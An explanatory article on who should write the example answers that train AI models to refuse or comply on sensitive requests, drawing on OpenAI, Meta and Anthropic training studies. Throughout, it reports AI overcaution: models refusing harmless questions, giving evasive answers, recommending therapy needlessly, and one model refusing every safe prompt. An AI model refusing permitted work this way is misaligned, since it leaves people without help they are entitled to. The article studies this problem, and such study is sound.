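# Who should write the example answers that teach AI models when to refuse and when to comply

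## What example answers are and what a writer needs to know

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a great deal of knowledge, but the model doesn't reliably answer questions. It may respond to one with another question or a page of forum chatter. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. Part of this later training concerns sensitive requests, about suicide, drugs, weapons or medical emergencies, where either a full answer or a refusal can do harm. One way to teach the model how to respond is to write the answer it should give to a request and add the pair to the training data. Such an example answer is called a *demonstration*.

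Companies and researchers have tried several kinds of writer. Crowdworkers take jobs by the task through an online platform, with little or no screening for knowledge of the subject. Screened contractors are non-specialists who pass a test of judgement or writing and stay on the project. Subject experts have professional training in the field that a request concerns, as a psychiatrist has for suicide risk. Lately a model often drafts the answer, and people edit the draft or write only the rules it follows. Psychiatrists know more about suicide than the other writers do, which is the main reason to hire them, but it is hard to establish whether their knowledge reaches the trained model. Very few studies change only the writer and then train a model on the answers. Most measure the written answers, or how far raters agree about them.

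### From a written answer to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Later work builds on this recipe. The training set for the first step held about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends), each with an answer written by a contractor. OpenAI then used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the model gives to the words of those answers.

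A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the first few tokens of the written answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training looks at only one of these probabilities, the one for the token that the writer actually put there. In its standard form, the loss for a demonstration with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

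where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and training nudges those numbers to make the sum smaller. If the model gave the writer's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Words that the model would have produced anyway teach it almost nothing, and unexpected ones pull hard.

The sum doesn't depend on whether the answer is true or kind. A mistaken dose is counted in the same way as a correct one. So whatever makes an expert's answers better has to appear in the tokens, across enough prompts for the model to learn a pattern instead of memorising a few replies.

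The formula also applies when writers disagree. Suppose a share $a$ of the writers open with a refusal and the rest answer directly, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two groups. If $p$ is the model's probability of refusing, the average loss on that opening choice is $-a\log p - (1-a)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest when $p = a$. In this idealised case, if seven in ten writers refuse, the model will refuse at random about seven times in ten rather than learning a compromise between the writers.

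Writing is only one of the jobs that people do here. An annotator labels, ranks or rates answers, and may be the same person who writes them. Annotators working for Ouyang and colleagues ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. The researchers turned each ranking into pairs and used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score $r$. For a pair in which the annotator preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss is

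$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores amount to a prediction that the annotator would pick either answer half the time; a gap of 2 amounts to a prediction of about 88%.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty, $\beta \log(\pi^{\text{RL}}/\pi^{\text{SFT}})$, that grows as the model moves away from its fine-tuned version. The demonstrations therefore still influence the model after it stops training to imitate them. The reward model also started from the fine-tuned model.

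An expert can thus influence a model by writing answers, ranking them, or both, and these influences are hard to separate in the finished model. In OpenAI's study of rule-based rewards, annotators rated four answers to each prompt and then supplied an ideal one, either pasting in an existing answer or writing their own. A model can also write the answers. In the fine-tuning step of what OpenAI calls safe-completion training, a model reads the written policy and composes the answer, and developers train on the result.

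### Kinds of answer, and the two policies behind them

An example answer can teach a model how to refuse as well as whether to refuse. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes three types of response. A hard refusal contains a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help, and nothing more. A soft refusal also declines, but with care for the person. For example, if someone asks for methods of self-harm, the answer acknowledges their emotional state and withholds the methods. Compliance is a full answer.

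*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) added a type between these, the safe completion, which gives as much help as the policy allows and leaves out the harmful part. In one case, the question is about the most effective strategies of car thieves, and the model may give only a broad overview of commonly known methods.

These labels are not standard across the field, which matters when comparing refusal rates. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read images as well as text, points out that an answer that declines and then offers something constructive is a refusal under one widely used scheme and a safe completion under OpenAI's. The first scheme comes from *OR-Bench* (2024), a set of 80,000 prompts for catching needless refusals. *OR-Bench* itself concludes that refusal is "a false binary" and asks for finer definitions.

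Two documents determine which type of answer is right for a request. The content policy defines which requests count as unsafe, and the behaviour policy sets out how the model should answer each class of request. Mu and colleagues, for example, used a simplified policy that they say does not reflect any real one. Its content section on self-harm sorts requests into three classes: neutral, educational or fictional mentions of suicide; expressions of intent; and requests for instructions. Its behaviour section calls for the model to comply with requests in the first class and give soft refusals in the other two.

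A writer can therefore misread a request or respond badly to one they have understood. They may mistake the novelist for a person in danger, or recognise that a message is suicidal and still reply with a curt "I can't help with that."

Policies also change even when the facts don't. Yuan and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI policy under which the model refused outright if a prompt sought, or too closely resembled, advice for wrongdoing. Under their revision, the decision depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Refusing a question about car theft can therefore be correct under the old policy and a mistake under the new one.

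Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should answer under the policy. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a study of AI in cancer care, places such requests near "a conservative safety boundary". The newest models rarely refuse health questions outright. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) put 610 mental-health conversations to 20 models, and 18 of them refused none. Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), mostly questions about psychiatric medication and clinicians' requests about patient care, and Claude Fable 5 refused three. The study tested finished models, so its results can't be traced to anyone's example answers. The refusals came back as empty replies with a refusal code, so a filter around the model may have produced them. Because outright refusals are so rare, the writer's choices probably matter more for what an answer includes and omits than for whether the model answers at all.

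### Four things a writer may know

The word "expertise" tends to cover four kinds of knowledge, and a writer can have any one of them without the others. The first is knowledge of the subject, such as how a drug acts, which combinations are dangerous, and which detail in a message should cause alarm. The second is knowledge of the policy. The third is knowing how to write an answer that a model can usefully imitate. The fourth is knowledge of the people asking: who they are, where they live and what they can do with the reply.

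A toxicologist who has never read the policy will answer a question about a poison with what a colleague would want to know, and much of that may be what the policy tells the model to withhold. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, includes a milder example from medicine (OpenAI, 2025). In the October 2025 edition, since revised, a user gets dizzy and cannot see when standing up quickly, and the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" is labeled a violation. OpenAI wanted the reply to give the likely causes, including that one, and advice on when to see a doctor, so a physician could make the correct diagnosis and still write a bad example answer.

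The same edition has a pair of prompts about the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should do the arithmetic for a user who merely asks, and decline for a user who wants to be sure of buying enough explosives. OpenAI also lists it as a violation to ask the first user what the figure is for, since the assistant should not quiz people to decide whether to refuse. An engineer might naturally ask that question. Writers would have to read the rule to know it, because knowledge of geometry or explosives would not lead them to it.

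A contractor who knows the policy thoroughly can still write a wrong answer about medication if they don't know the dosing limits. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about over-the-counter painkillers, most of them from Reddit. One model, GPT-4o-mini, approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, because the total stayed within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg. It missed the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. A contractor who had looked up only the daily maximum could write the same answer in a warm tone and without breaking any rule in the policy. An annotator who also didn't know the single-dose limit would have no reason to mark it down.

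OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's written principles come with short examples, usually one good answer and one bad one to a hard prompt, partly because the examples also demonstrate the desired style. The writer's skill is easiest to see when the facts are right. In one Model Spec example, a user says they might kill themselves, and the reply opens by saying the assistant is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one, and gives the number of the national suicide lifeline. The number is correct and the advice is sound, but OpenAI classes the reply as a violation and prefers one that begins with what the person is feeling. An experienced clinician may do this well in person and less well on the page, because an example answer has to work as text from a program that cannot examine anyone or call back the next day. OpenAI also rejects a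 reply in which the assistant tells a frightened user with a stranger outside the house that it is contacting the police.

The writer mostly has to guess about the people asking. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their contractors had not written the users' prompts, so a contractor could misunderstand what a user meant. OpenAI says the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or intent either. Age alone can change the right answer. OpenAI's *updating model spec with teen protections* describes extra care for under-18s on subjects such as body image, dangerous substances and self-harm. Experts can work on such policies without writing answers, for example by reviewing drafts, as the American Psychological Association did with an early version of those rules.

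What an asker can do with the reply matters as much as who they are. *IatroBench* (2026) consists of medical scenarios in which the asker can't follow the usual advice. In one, a layperson needs a schedule for coming off benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Safety training makes a model less likely to supply one, but a refusal does nothing about the risk of withdrawal seizures. A single physician wrote all the scenarios from published guidelines, so they reflect one doctor's view of the right answer. Still, they show why a writer has to consider the subject and the asker's circumstances together, since telling someone to see their doctor is harmless only if they have one.

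### One question, three answers

A writer might have to answer the question "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" with no other context. The sender may be someone with toothache and a cupboard full of cold remedies, a nursing student, a parent holding an open packet, or someone thinking about suicide. The model will imitate the writer's answer for all of them.

One plausible demonstration is a refusal saying that the assistant cannot help with this and that anyone thinking of hurting themselves should call or text 988. Its writer knows there is a rule about self-harm and is trying to follow it. The October 2025 Model Spec does extend the supportive approach to ambiguous messages that come with worrying details about distress or harmful means, and a cautious contractor could read a dangerous quantity of a drug as a harmful means. But in OpenAI's example of an ambiguous message, the user has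 lost a job, cannot pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The message about toothache shows no distress, and the refusal leaves the person who sent it no better informed.

The refusal's writer also made a smaller mistake by giving 988, which is an American number. Americans call this drug acetaminophen, so someone who writes "paracetamol" is probably in another country. Mu and colleagues found the same mistake in real data, where some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US hotline.

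The toxicologist's demonstration instead gives the amount, relative to body weight, above which liver injury becomes likely. It explains why some patients are at greater risk and adds that a person can feel well for the first day while the damage proceeds. All of this is accurate, but it gives a suicidal reader a dose to aim for. Almost as bad, the reader with toothache may conclude that any amount below the poisoning threshold is fine to take.

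A third writer bases the answer on the dose limits printed on the packet. On the US labels that Kousar and colleagues used, the limit for 500 mg caplets is 1,000 mg every six hours and 3,000 mg in a day. For 325 mg tablets, the daily limit is 3,250 mg. These limits apply even though the familiar general maximum is 4,000 mg. Labels differ between countries, so the writer tells readers to check their own. The writer also warns that other remedies may contain the same drug, and that anyone who has gone over the limit should get medical advice at once, even if they feel well. The writer deliberately leaves out the toxic threshold, and ends with a plain sentence telling readers who are thinking of self-harm how to find a crisis line where they live.

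This answer is a safe completion, and it draws on everything a writer needs to know. The limits come from a label that anybody can read. The instruction not to wait for symptoms comes from medical knowledge, the decision to leave something out comes from the policy, and the closing sentence comes from some idea of who sends such messages. No one person had to supply all of this. The answer also doesn't suit every case. If the user adds a sentence expressing despair, a soft refusal should replace it, and a ward nurse would need more detail.

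The label part of the third answer may not need a specialist. Two annotators working from the labels and a shared guide gave the same verdict (yes, no, or not enough information) on 222 of the 230 questions that Kousar and colleagues collected. But their agreement on verdicts doesn't show that they could write the reply.

Using the rules in a live conversation looks harder. When the researchers put a sheet of drug facts into the prompt, all eight models became more accurate, but six became worse at noticing when a question lacked a fact they needed. For example, one person asked whether they could take a second 500 mg of paracetamol because the first had not helped enough. The answer depends on when they took the first dose, which they had not said. The researchers varied the prompts given to finished models and did not train them on written answers, so the result is only a hint about demonstrations.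 It suggests that a pharmacist's habit of asking for missing details could help a model more than the pharmacist's facts.

### The case for expert writers

People usually argue for expert writers by saying that experts know more, so a model that imitates them will answer better. This argument works only if five premises are all true, and those premises require different kinds of evidence.

1. **Experts' answers are better.** The comparison has to be with the answers that the company would otherwise have used, and on a stated measure, such as accuracy, fit with the policy or usefulness to the asker. Blind ratings of written answers can test this without training any model.

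2. **Experts agree enough to give one target.** Supervised fine-tuning reproduces a split among writers as a split in the model's behaviour. If psychiatrists differ over whether to ask a distressed user directly about suicide, then hiring more psychiatrists will not settle what the model does. The relevant measure is inter-rater agreement, how far different raters reach the same judgement of the same answer.

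3. **The model learns what makes the answers better.** It might instead pick up their length, their professional vocabulary or their habit of opening with sympathy, and reinforcement learning might later wash out even the good parts. Only tests on a trained model bear on this.

4. **Cheaper selection, training or instructions would not do as well.** An untrained crowdworker with a one-page brief is a weak rival. The serious ones are a screened contractor with a detailed guide, and a model that drafts from the policy while an expert checks a sample. A fair test would give each the same prompts, train a model on each set of answers and compare the models.

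5. **The gain is worth the price.** The price includes the experts' fees, the delay while they find the time, and the demonstrations that never get written because there are too few experts to write them. The same money could also pay for more testing, or for an expert's month on the policy itself, where one corrected rule changes every answer that follows it.

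## Selecting and training writers who are not specialists

Paying for experts is hard to justify if cheaper writers, carefully selected and well trained, would produce equally good answers. OpenAI and Meta both relied on such writers for their early assistants. Their papers describe how the companies selected and trained them, but don't show that careful selection improved the answers. The best evidence on that question comes from a randomised trial in which people wrote reading-comprehension questions.

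### OpenAI's screening test

For InstructGPT, in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates went through a screening with four parts:

- They marked which prompts and answers in a set were sensitive, meaning likely to stir strong negative feelings. The researchers had marked the same set and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
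- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality. The researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and took the average.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and it wanted a team that could cover many areas between them.

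The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 on writing. OpenAI treated these as soft limits, and the researchers used their judgement to make the final choice without seeing the candidates' names.

A 75% cutoff is stricter than it sounds. On a choice between two answers, random guessing would match the researchers half the time, so 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. In earlier work on summaries, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, researchers agreed with each other about as often, at 73%, give or take four points.

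The flagging score is harder to interpret because it depends on the mix of texts. If three in ten are sensitive, a candidate who flags nothing still agrees with the researchers 70% of the time. A single percentage also does not distinguish missed dangers, which lead to harmful answers, from false alarms, which lead to over-refusal.

Agreement with the researchers measures how well a candidate reproduces their judgement, so it can't reveal the researchers' own mistakes. A retired pharmacist who marked down an answer for a dosing error the researchers had missed would lose points. The writing test is closer to the real job because the candidate composes an answer, but it was graded by the same researchers, who would miss the same kinds of error.

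During the project, the screened contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without screening, to see whether people who had produced no training data would like the model too. That group agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, so the screening did not produce a more uniform team. The higher agreement does not necessarily mean the unscreened group was better. They may have relied on a simple cue such as length, or the screened contractors may have disagreed more because they noticed more kinds of offence.

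Both groups preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of the fifth group with 69.6%. Swapping one set of screened contractors for another therefore seems to matter little for ranking. The experiment didn't involve written answers, and OpenAI didn't train a second model on demonstrations by unscreened writers, so the effect of the screening on the finished model is unknown.

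The contractors also had few chances to use the skill that the writing test measured. Of the demonstration prompts that OpenAI labelled for sensitivity, 0.9% were sensitive, which would be about 115 prompts if that share held across the training set. Most of the answers were also short. For prompts that contractors wrote themselves, half the demonstrations were 18 tokens or fewer, about one sentence. While the contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, because it had left refusals for later work. InstructGPT is the best-documented case of screening writers for sensitive subjects, but the resulting model mostly did what users asked, even when that might cause harm.

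The training and support OpenAI gave contractors after hiring them may have mattered as much as the test. OpenAI trained them on the project and wrote detailed instructions for each task, and its researchers answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team small to make this contact possible.

### One writer and eighty answers

In an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers made most of the judgements in the brief they gave the writer. For *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021), they hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions. They had already drawn up a position on each of eight sensitive topics. On health, for instance, the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and the researchers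 checked and edited those answers afterwards. The other ten covered topics where the model had done badly, and the writer answered these from an outline. The answers ran from 40 to 340 words.

Solaiman and Dennison then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on the set and tested them on 40 new questions, 34 of which resembled nothing in the training set. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had produced it. The fine-tuned models scored higher in every category, but the average rose much more on relationships (from 3.04 to 4.23) than on terrorism (from 3.26 to 3.47). The largest models improved the most.

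The researchers also trained control models on 100 passages from books and encyclopedia articles, to test whether any good prose would have the same effect. On an automatic measure of toxicity, these models scored between the original models and those trained on the 80 answers. Good writing seems to account for part of the gain, and the positions taken in the answers for more of it, but the control passages also differed in format because they weren't answers to questions.

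According to an appendix, one of the two researchers wrote the answers herself in a first attempt. The trained model's output was substandard, about as good as the samples it had learned from, and it also tended to be more biased. The researchers hired a professional writer to fix this. The researcher must have known the intended positions better than almost anyone, so this is a small piece of evidence that knowing the policy doesn't make someone a good writer of demonstrations. It is only an anecdote, since the paper gives no scores for the first attempt and doesn't say what else changed between the two attempts.

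One of the ten outlined answers shows what a writer can add to a brief. The question was "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" The outline treated this as a medical question, with instructions to refer the person to a licensed professional and not to encourage remedies such as essential oils. The finished answer opens by recognising that the person may be afraid, suggests telling someone they trust, and gives the number of the National Domestic Violence Hotline. It does not mention the scar. The writer needed no clinical training to see that the abuse, which the outline did not address, mattered most. But the answer omitted the medical referral, which someone with a fresh injury might need, and the hotline serves only the United States.

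### Meta's vendors

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's model of that name, describes a larger operation, in which Meta set aside millions of ready-made training examples as too poor or too uniform and bought new ones from outside companies until it had 27,540. Meta found that models could perform markedly differently depending on which company supplied the examples. This is one of the few statements from a large developer that who writes the answers affects the finished model. The paper gives no figures for the difference and doesn't explain what the better suppliers did differently. They may have hired better writers, paid them more, or checked their work.

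Meta used trained annotators to write both the prompt and the answer for each safety example. They first wrote a prompt that might lead the model into unsafe behaviour, on subjects including self-harm and medical advice, and then wrote the answer the model should have given. Under the guidelines, the answer should address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then add further information if possible.

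This arrangement has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. A writer who has just made up a dangerous prompt knows what the asker wants, but nobody could know what the person asking about paracetamol wanted. Annotators who answer only dangerous prompts they wrote themselves get no practice with unclear intent, and their examples teach the model little about innocent questions that look alarming.

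Meta stopped collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand because the model was already writing safe answers that were often more detailed than the average annotator's. Meta's researchers had also compared 180 human-written examples from the general training data with the model's own output, and found that the model's answers were often as good. They moved the annotators to comparing answers, which they thought was a better use of people's time. The demonstrations had probably shown the model what kind of answer to give, while pretraining supplied the detail. Solaiman and Dennison suspected much the same of their 80 answers.

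More detail doesn't always make an answer better, as the toxicologist's answer about paracetamol showed, and *Llama 2* doesn't report whether the longer answers were more accurate or followed the guidelines more closely. The comparison was also with the average annotator, so it doesn't show whether the model outperformed the best annotators or would have outperformed a nurse.

Meta measured over-refusal in models trained with different amounts of safety data, but it did not vary who wrote the data. It held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and raised the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000. Needless refusals became more common as the safety data grew. Even with all the safety data included, the model needlessly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they sound dangerous, such as a request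 for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

### A randomised trial of training methods

None of these projects separates the effect of choosing writers from the effects of everything else the company did. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) came closer with an experiment in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, though its task had nothing to do with safety or refusal. They randomly assigned workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a short passage. A good question had to be hard for a language model but still have one clear answer for a careful human reader.

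Workers in the baseline group received instructions and then wrote questions. Those in the justification group also explained, in one to three sentences, why each question was difficult. The other two groups began with a tutorial, and the best 60% went on to three practice rounds. After each round, graders scored the questions, sent the writers feedback and a bonus, and dropped the bottom fifth. Only 20% of the 150 people who completed the tutorial reached the final round.

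These last two groups differed in who did the grading. In one, experts graded every round. In the other, experts graded the first round, then promoted the best fifth of the workers to grade the rest, with five opinions on each question. The experts were the researchers and a colleague, so they were experts in the task, not in the subject of the passages.

The researchers measured difficulty as the gap between people's accuracy and a model's. They focused on questions that every human checker answered the same way, because a model can also fail when a question is vague. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for two language models of the time.

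| Protocol | Questions collected | Gap with RoBERTa | Gap with UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,558 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Written justification | 1,534 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Training, graded mostly by crowdworkers | 1,600 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Training, graded by experts | 1,580 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Expert grading roughly doubled the gap. Crowd grading helped against only one of the two models. Asking for justifications did not help, perhaps because many of them were copied and empty. Of 100 examined, nearly half were copies or near-copies of other justifications, and almost all of those said only that answering takes good knowledge.

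The crowd's grades were too noisy to steer anybody. Nangia and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed among raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The experts reached 0.65 and the crowdworkers 0.33, so crowdworkers removed only a third of the disagreement that random grading would give. The group's own history points the same way, since its questions became harder mainly between the first and second practice rounds, just after the one round that experts had graded. Crowd grading didn't even save money. It brought the cost of a question to $5.00, against $4.23 for the expert version with the experts' time included.

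This success has two limitations. The expert protocol combined a tutorial, feedback, bonuses and repeated dismissals, so the trial doesn't show whether the writers improved or the weaker ones simply left. The difference matters when the pool is small, because teaching can help every writer, while filtering requires enough writers to choose from. The better questions also didn't clearly make better training data. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on each set in turn and tested it on the others, no set had a clear advantage, though with only about 1,500 questions in each, they could have missed a modest benefit.

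Selection by rubric also had side effects. Graders rated each question's creativity, yet 15% of the questions from the expert-trained group were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3% in the baseline. The average length of the answer options grew from 3.7 words to 9.1. The questions' difficulty seems to have come from subtle wrong options, which the graders also rewarded. Writers on any project will learn what earns good marks, and those features will end up in the data whether or not anyone intended them to.

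### What practice does to annotators

If the weaker writers can't be replaced, it matters whether they improve with experience. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 people who labelled dialogues for techniques of social influence, such as flattery, aimed at adolescents. Ten were experts: five psychologists and five communication specialists. The other fifteen were five adolescents, five parents and five teachers. Everyone had some training at the start. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 more over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again. After the first round, the organisers held a calibration session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. Specialists can need such sessions too. Three psychiatrists whose ratings are discussed later had 90 minutes of calibration.

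After three weeks of practice, everyone worked faster and felt more certain. Average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, with increases in all the groups. Agreement barely changed. Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and from 0.290 to 0.286 among the non-experts, and the overall change was not statistically significant. An annotator's growing confidence is therefore a poor reason to stop checking their work.

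The experts did list more consequences by the end when asked what might happen if the target gave in to the pressure, going from 2.28 per dialogue to 3.27. The non-experts went from 2.45 to 2.51. Practice apparently helped people who already had a framework for the subject notice more. Experts were also more consistent with their own earlier labels, at 0.514 against 0.394 for non-experts.

The study's design partly explains the gap between the groups. Among the non-experts, each dialogue went to one adolescent, one parent and one teacher, who may have disagreed because they see manipulation differently. Professional training would not necessarily remove that difference.

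Markiewicz and colleagues also found that models learned slightly more from the later labels. A model that saw 30 labelled examples in its prompt scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Fine-tuning a smaller model gave a difference of 0.007. But the test labels came from the same 25 people during the main round, so part of the gain could reflect habits that the team had settled into by then. The experiment pooled the labels from all the groups, so it doesn't compare models trained on experts' labels with models trained on laypeople's, and nobody in the study wrote example answers.

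Many projects use a simpler method, a short screening quiz. Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) used one in *SAFETUTORS* to choose people to check the examples in a test of AI tutors. Candidates had to get 8 of 10 items right. All three doctoral students passed, as did six of seven undergraduates and 24 of 33 crowdworkers, who already held science or engineering degrees and had good records on the platform. The undergraduates answered different questions from the others, so the pass rates can't be used to rank the groups by ability.

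A ten-question quiz screens out guessers better than it screens out mediocre annotators. If each question has two possible answers and passing takes at least 8 correct, someone who guesses has a 5% chance of passing. Someone who is right 70% of the time, and will therefore mislabel three items in ten, passes 38% of the time, or about 62% with one retry. Someone who is right 90% of the time still fails 7% of attempts. The quiz can't reliably distinguish good annotators from fair ones, and choosing the right label is easier to test than writing a reply.

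### Hiring and training people to write refusals

The grader's role is the part of Nangia and colleagues' trial that should carry over best to refusals. The experts who graded the work had designed the task and knew exactly what they wanted. For refusals, the equivalent is the person who wrote the behaviour policy. It makes sense for that person to read each writer's first dozen answers and explain what is wrong with them, then read the next dozen and let go of the writers who don't improve. Having the writers grade each other, or asking them to justify every refusal if nobody reads the justifications, seems likely to waste more effort than it saves.

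In the trial, the researchers could check whether a question was hard by running a model on it. There is no comparable outside check on whether a reply to a suicidal stranger is good, so the graders' opinion becomes both the measure of quality and what writers aim for. If the graders lean towards caution, they will keep the cautious writers. A model tends to copy how often its writers refuse. If training the writers cut the share who refuse some class of request from 30% to 5%, the model would become more consistent, which is welcome if those requests deserve an answer. But the same training could just as easily raise the share to 95%.

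A hiring test can guard against overcautious writers if it includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. OpenAI screened for people who were very likely to detect sensitive content, and Meta asked its annotators to invent attacks. Someone who sees danger everywhere may do well at both. A test for writers of refusals would need to pair a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a candy, with a real request for drugs, and the harmless version of the Model Spec's spherical-bomb question with the dangerous one. It should count missed dangers and needless refusals separately, and have candidates write replies instead of only choosing labels.

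A test of this kind can't give a contractor medical knowledge, and a policy author can't teach what they don't know. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for. That is sensible when they are comparing answers, but a similar rule for demonstrations would leave the training set with no examples on the topics where a wrong fact could do the most damage. Other gaps are easier to close because they come from the instructions writers are given. Even experienced safety annotators, like those OpenAI has used, can only follow a policy as well as its instructions explain it.

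## How unclear instructions produce over-refusal

Anthropic deliberately gave crowdworkers almost no definition of harm when it collected data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers mostly let the workers follow their own intuitions, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers had vetted them on how well they wrote, not on their judgement of harm. When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

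For the harm data, the workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two answers, and the researchers counted the other as better. Nobody wrote example answers. An answer like "I can't answer that" is hardly ever the more harmful of two, so it would usually be counted as better without anyone judging it a good reply. Early models trained on this data gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

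Bai and colleagues concluded that their data showed the model only what to avoid. A better reply to a dangerous request might explain the danger or try to talk the person out of it, as a hostage negotiator would. But each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so the model saw few good replies after the opening turn.

This tendency to refuse can spread to ordinary questions. A reward model trained only on the harm comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people found helpful. The researchers suspected that a reward model trained on both kinds of data first identifies the kind of prompt and then scores the answer accordingly. If so, it would score answers to a harmless question that sounds dangerous as if the question were dangerous. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more ordinary prompts in reinforcement learning. When asked who the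 most beautiful person is, one of Solaiman and Dennison's sensitive questions, the final model still declined to answer because it was "just an AI assistant".

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the same group's paper about training a model on written principles, blamed the workers' choices more directly, saying that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The group attributed this to having simply asked workers for the more harmless answer, and added in a footnote that asking for the more harmful one may also have contributed. Anthropic had not told the workers how to choose between a curt refusal and a thoughtful explanation when both were equally harmless.

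For their new tests, the researchers told workers to prefer the thoughtful answer in such cases. The model trained on harm data then had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful. Its score also fell in the later stages of training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. These scores are based on which trained model's answers raters preferred. The researchers had also changed their supplier of workers and retrained the models, so the new instruction may not explain the whole difference.

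OpenAI had similar trouble with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), models trained on human feedback sometimes misbehaved on prompts where "instructions to labelers were underspecified". The next sentence adds that an early version of GPT-4 refused innocuous requests and hedged too much, but OpenAI did not claim that the vague instructions had caused the refusals.

OpenAI's remedy was to put the instructions into a written rubric and have a model use it to classify each answer as a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style, disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe. It also had models rewrite forbidden requests into permissible ones that were as similar as possible, and checked that GPT-4 didn't refuse those. GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82%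 less often than GPT-3.5 and followed the policy on sensitive requests 29% more often, but neither figure measures needless refusals separately.

### Experienced annotators and a model that refused everything

Anthropic's crowdworkers had so little guidance that we can't tell from their results whether good instructions would have been enough. In OpenAI's later study of rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues used annotators who knew both the content policy and the behaviour policy and had spent several months labelling similar prompts. The training set held about 5,900 prompts on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. People judged that 2,679 deserved a full answer, 2,679 a hard refusal, and 513 a soft refusal.

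For each prompt, an annotator drew four answers from a model trained only to be helpful and rated them from 1 to 7. Under the detailed guidelines, a perfect hard refusal earned a 7, a wordy one scored lower, and an answer with disallowed content got a 1. The researchers used each annotator's ideal answer, pasted or newly written, as a demonstration and trained the reward model on the ratings.

The first model they trained this way refused every safe prompt in the test set. It also had a perfect safety score, which any model can get by refusing everything.

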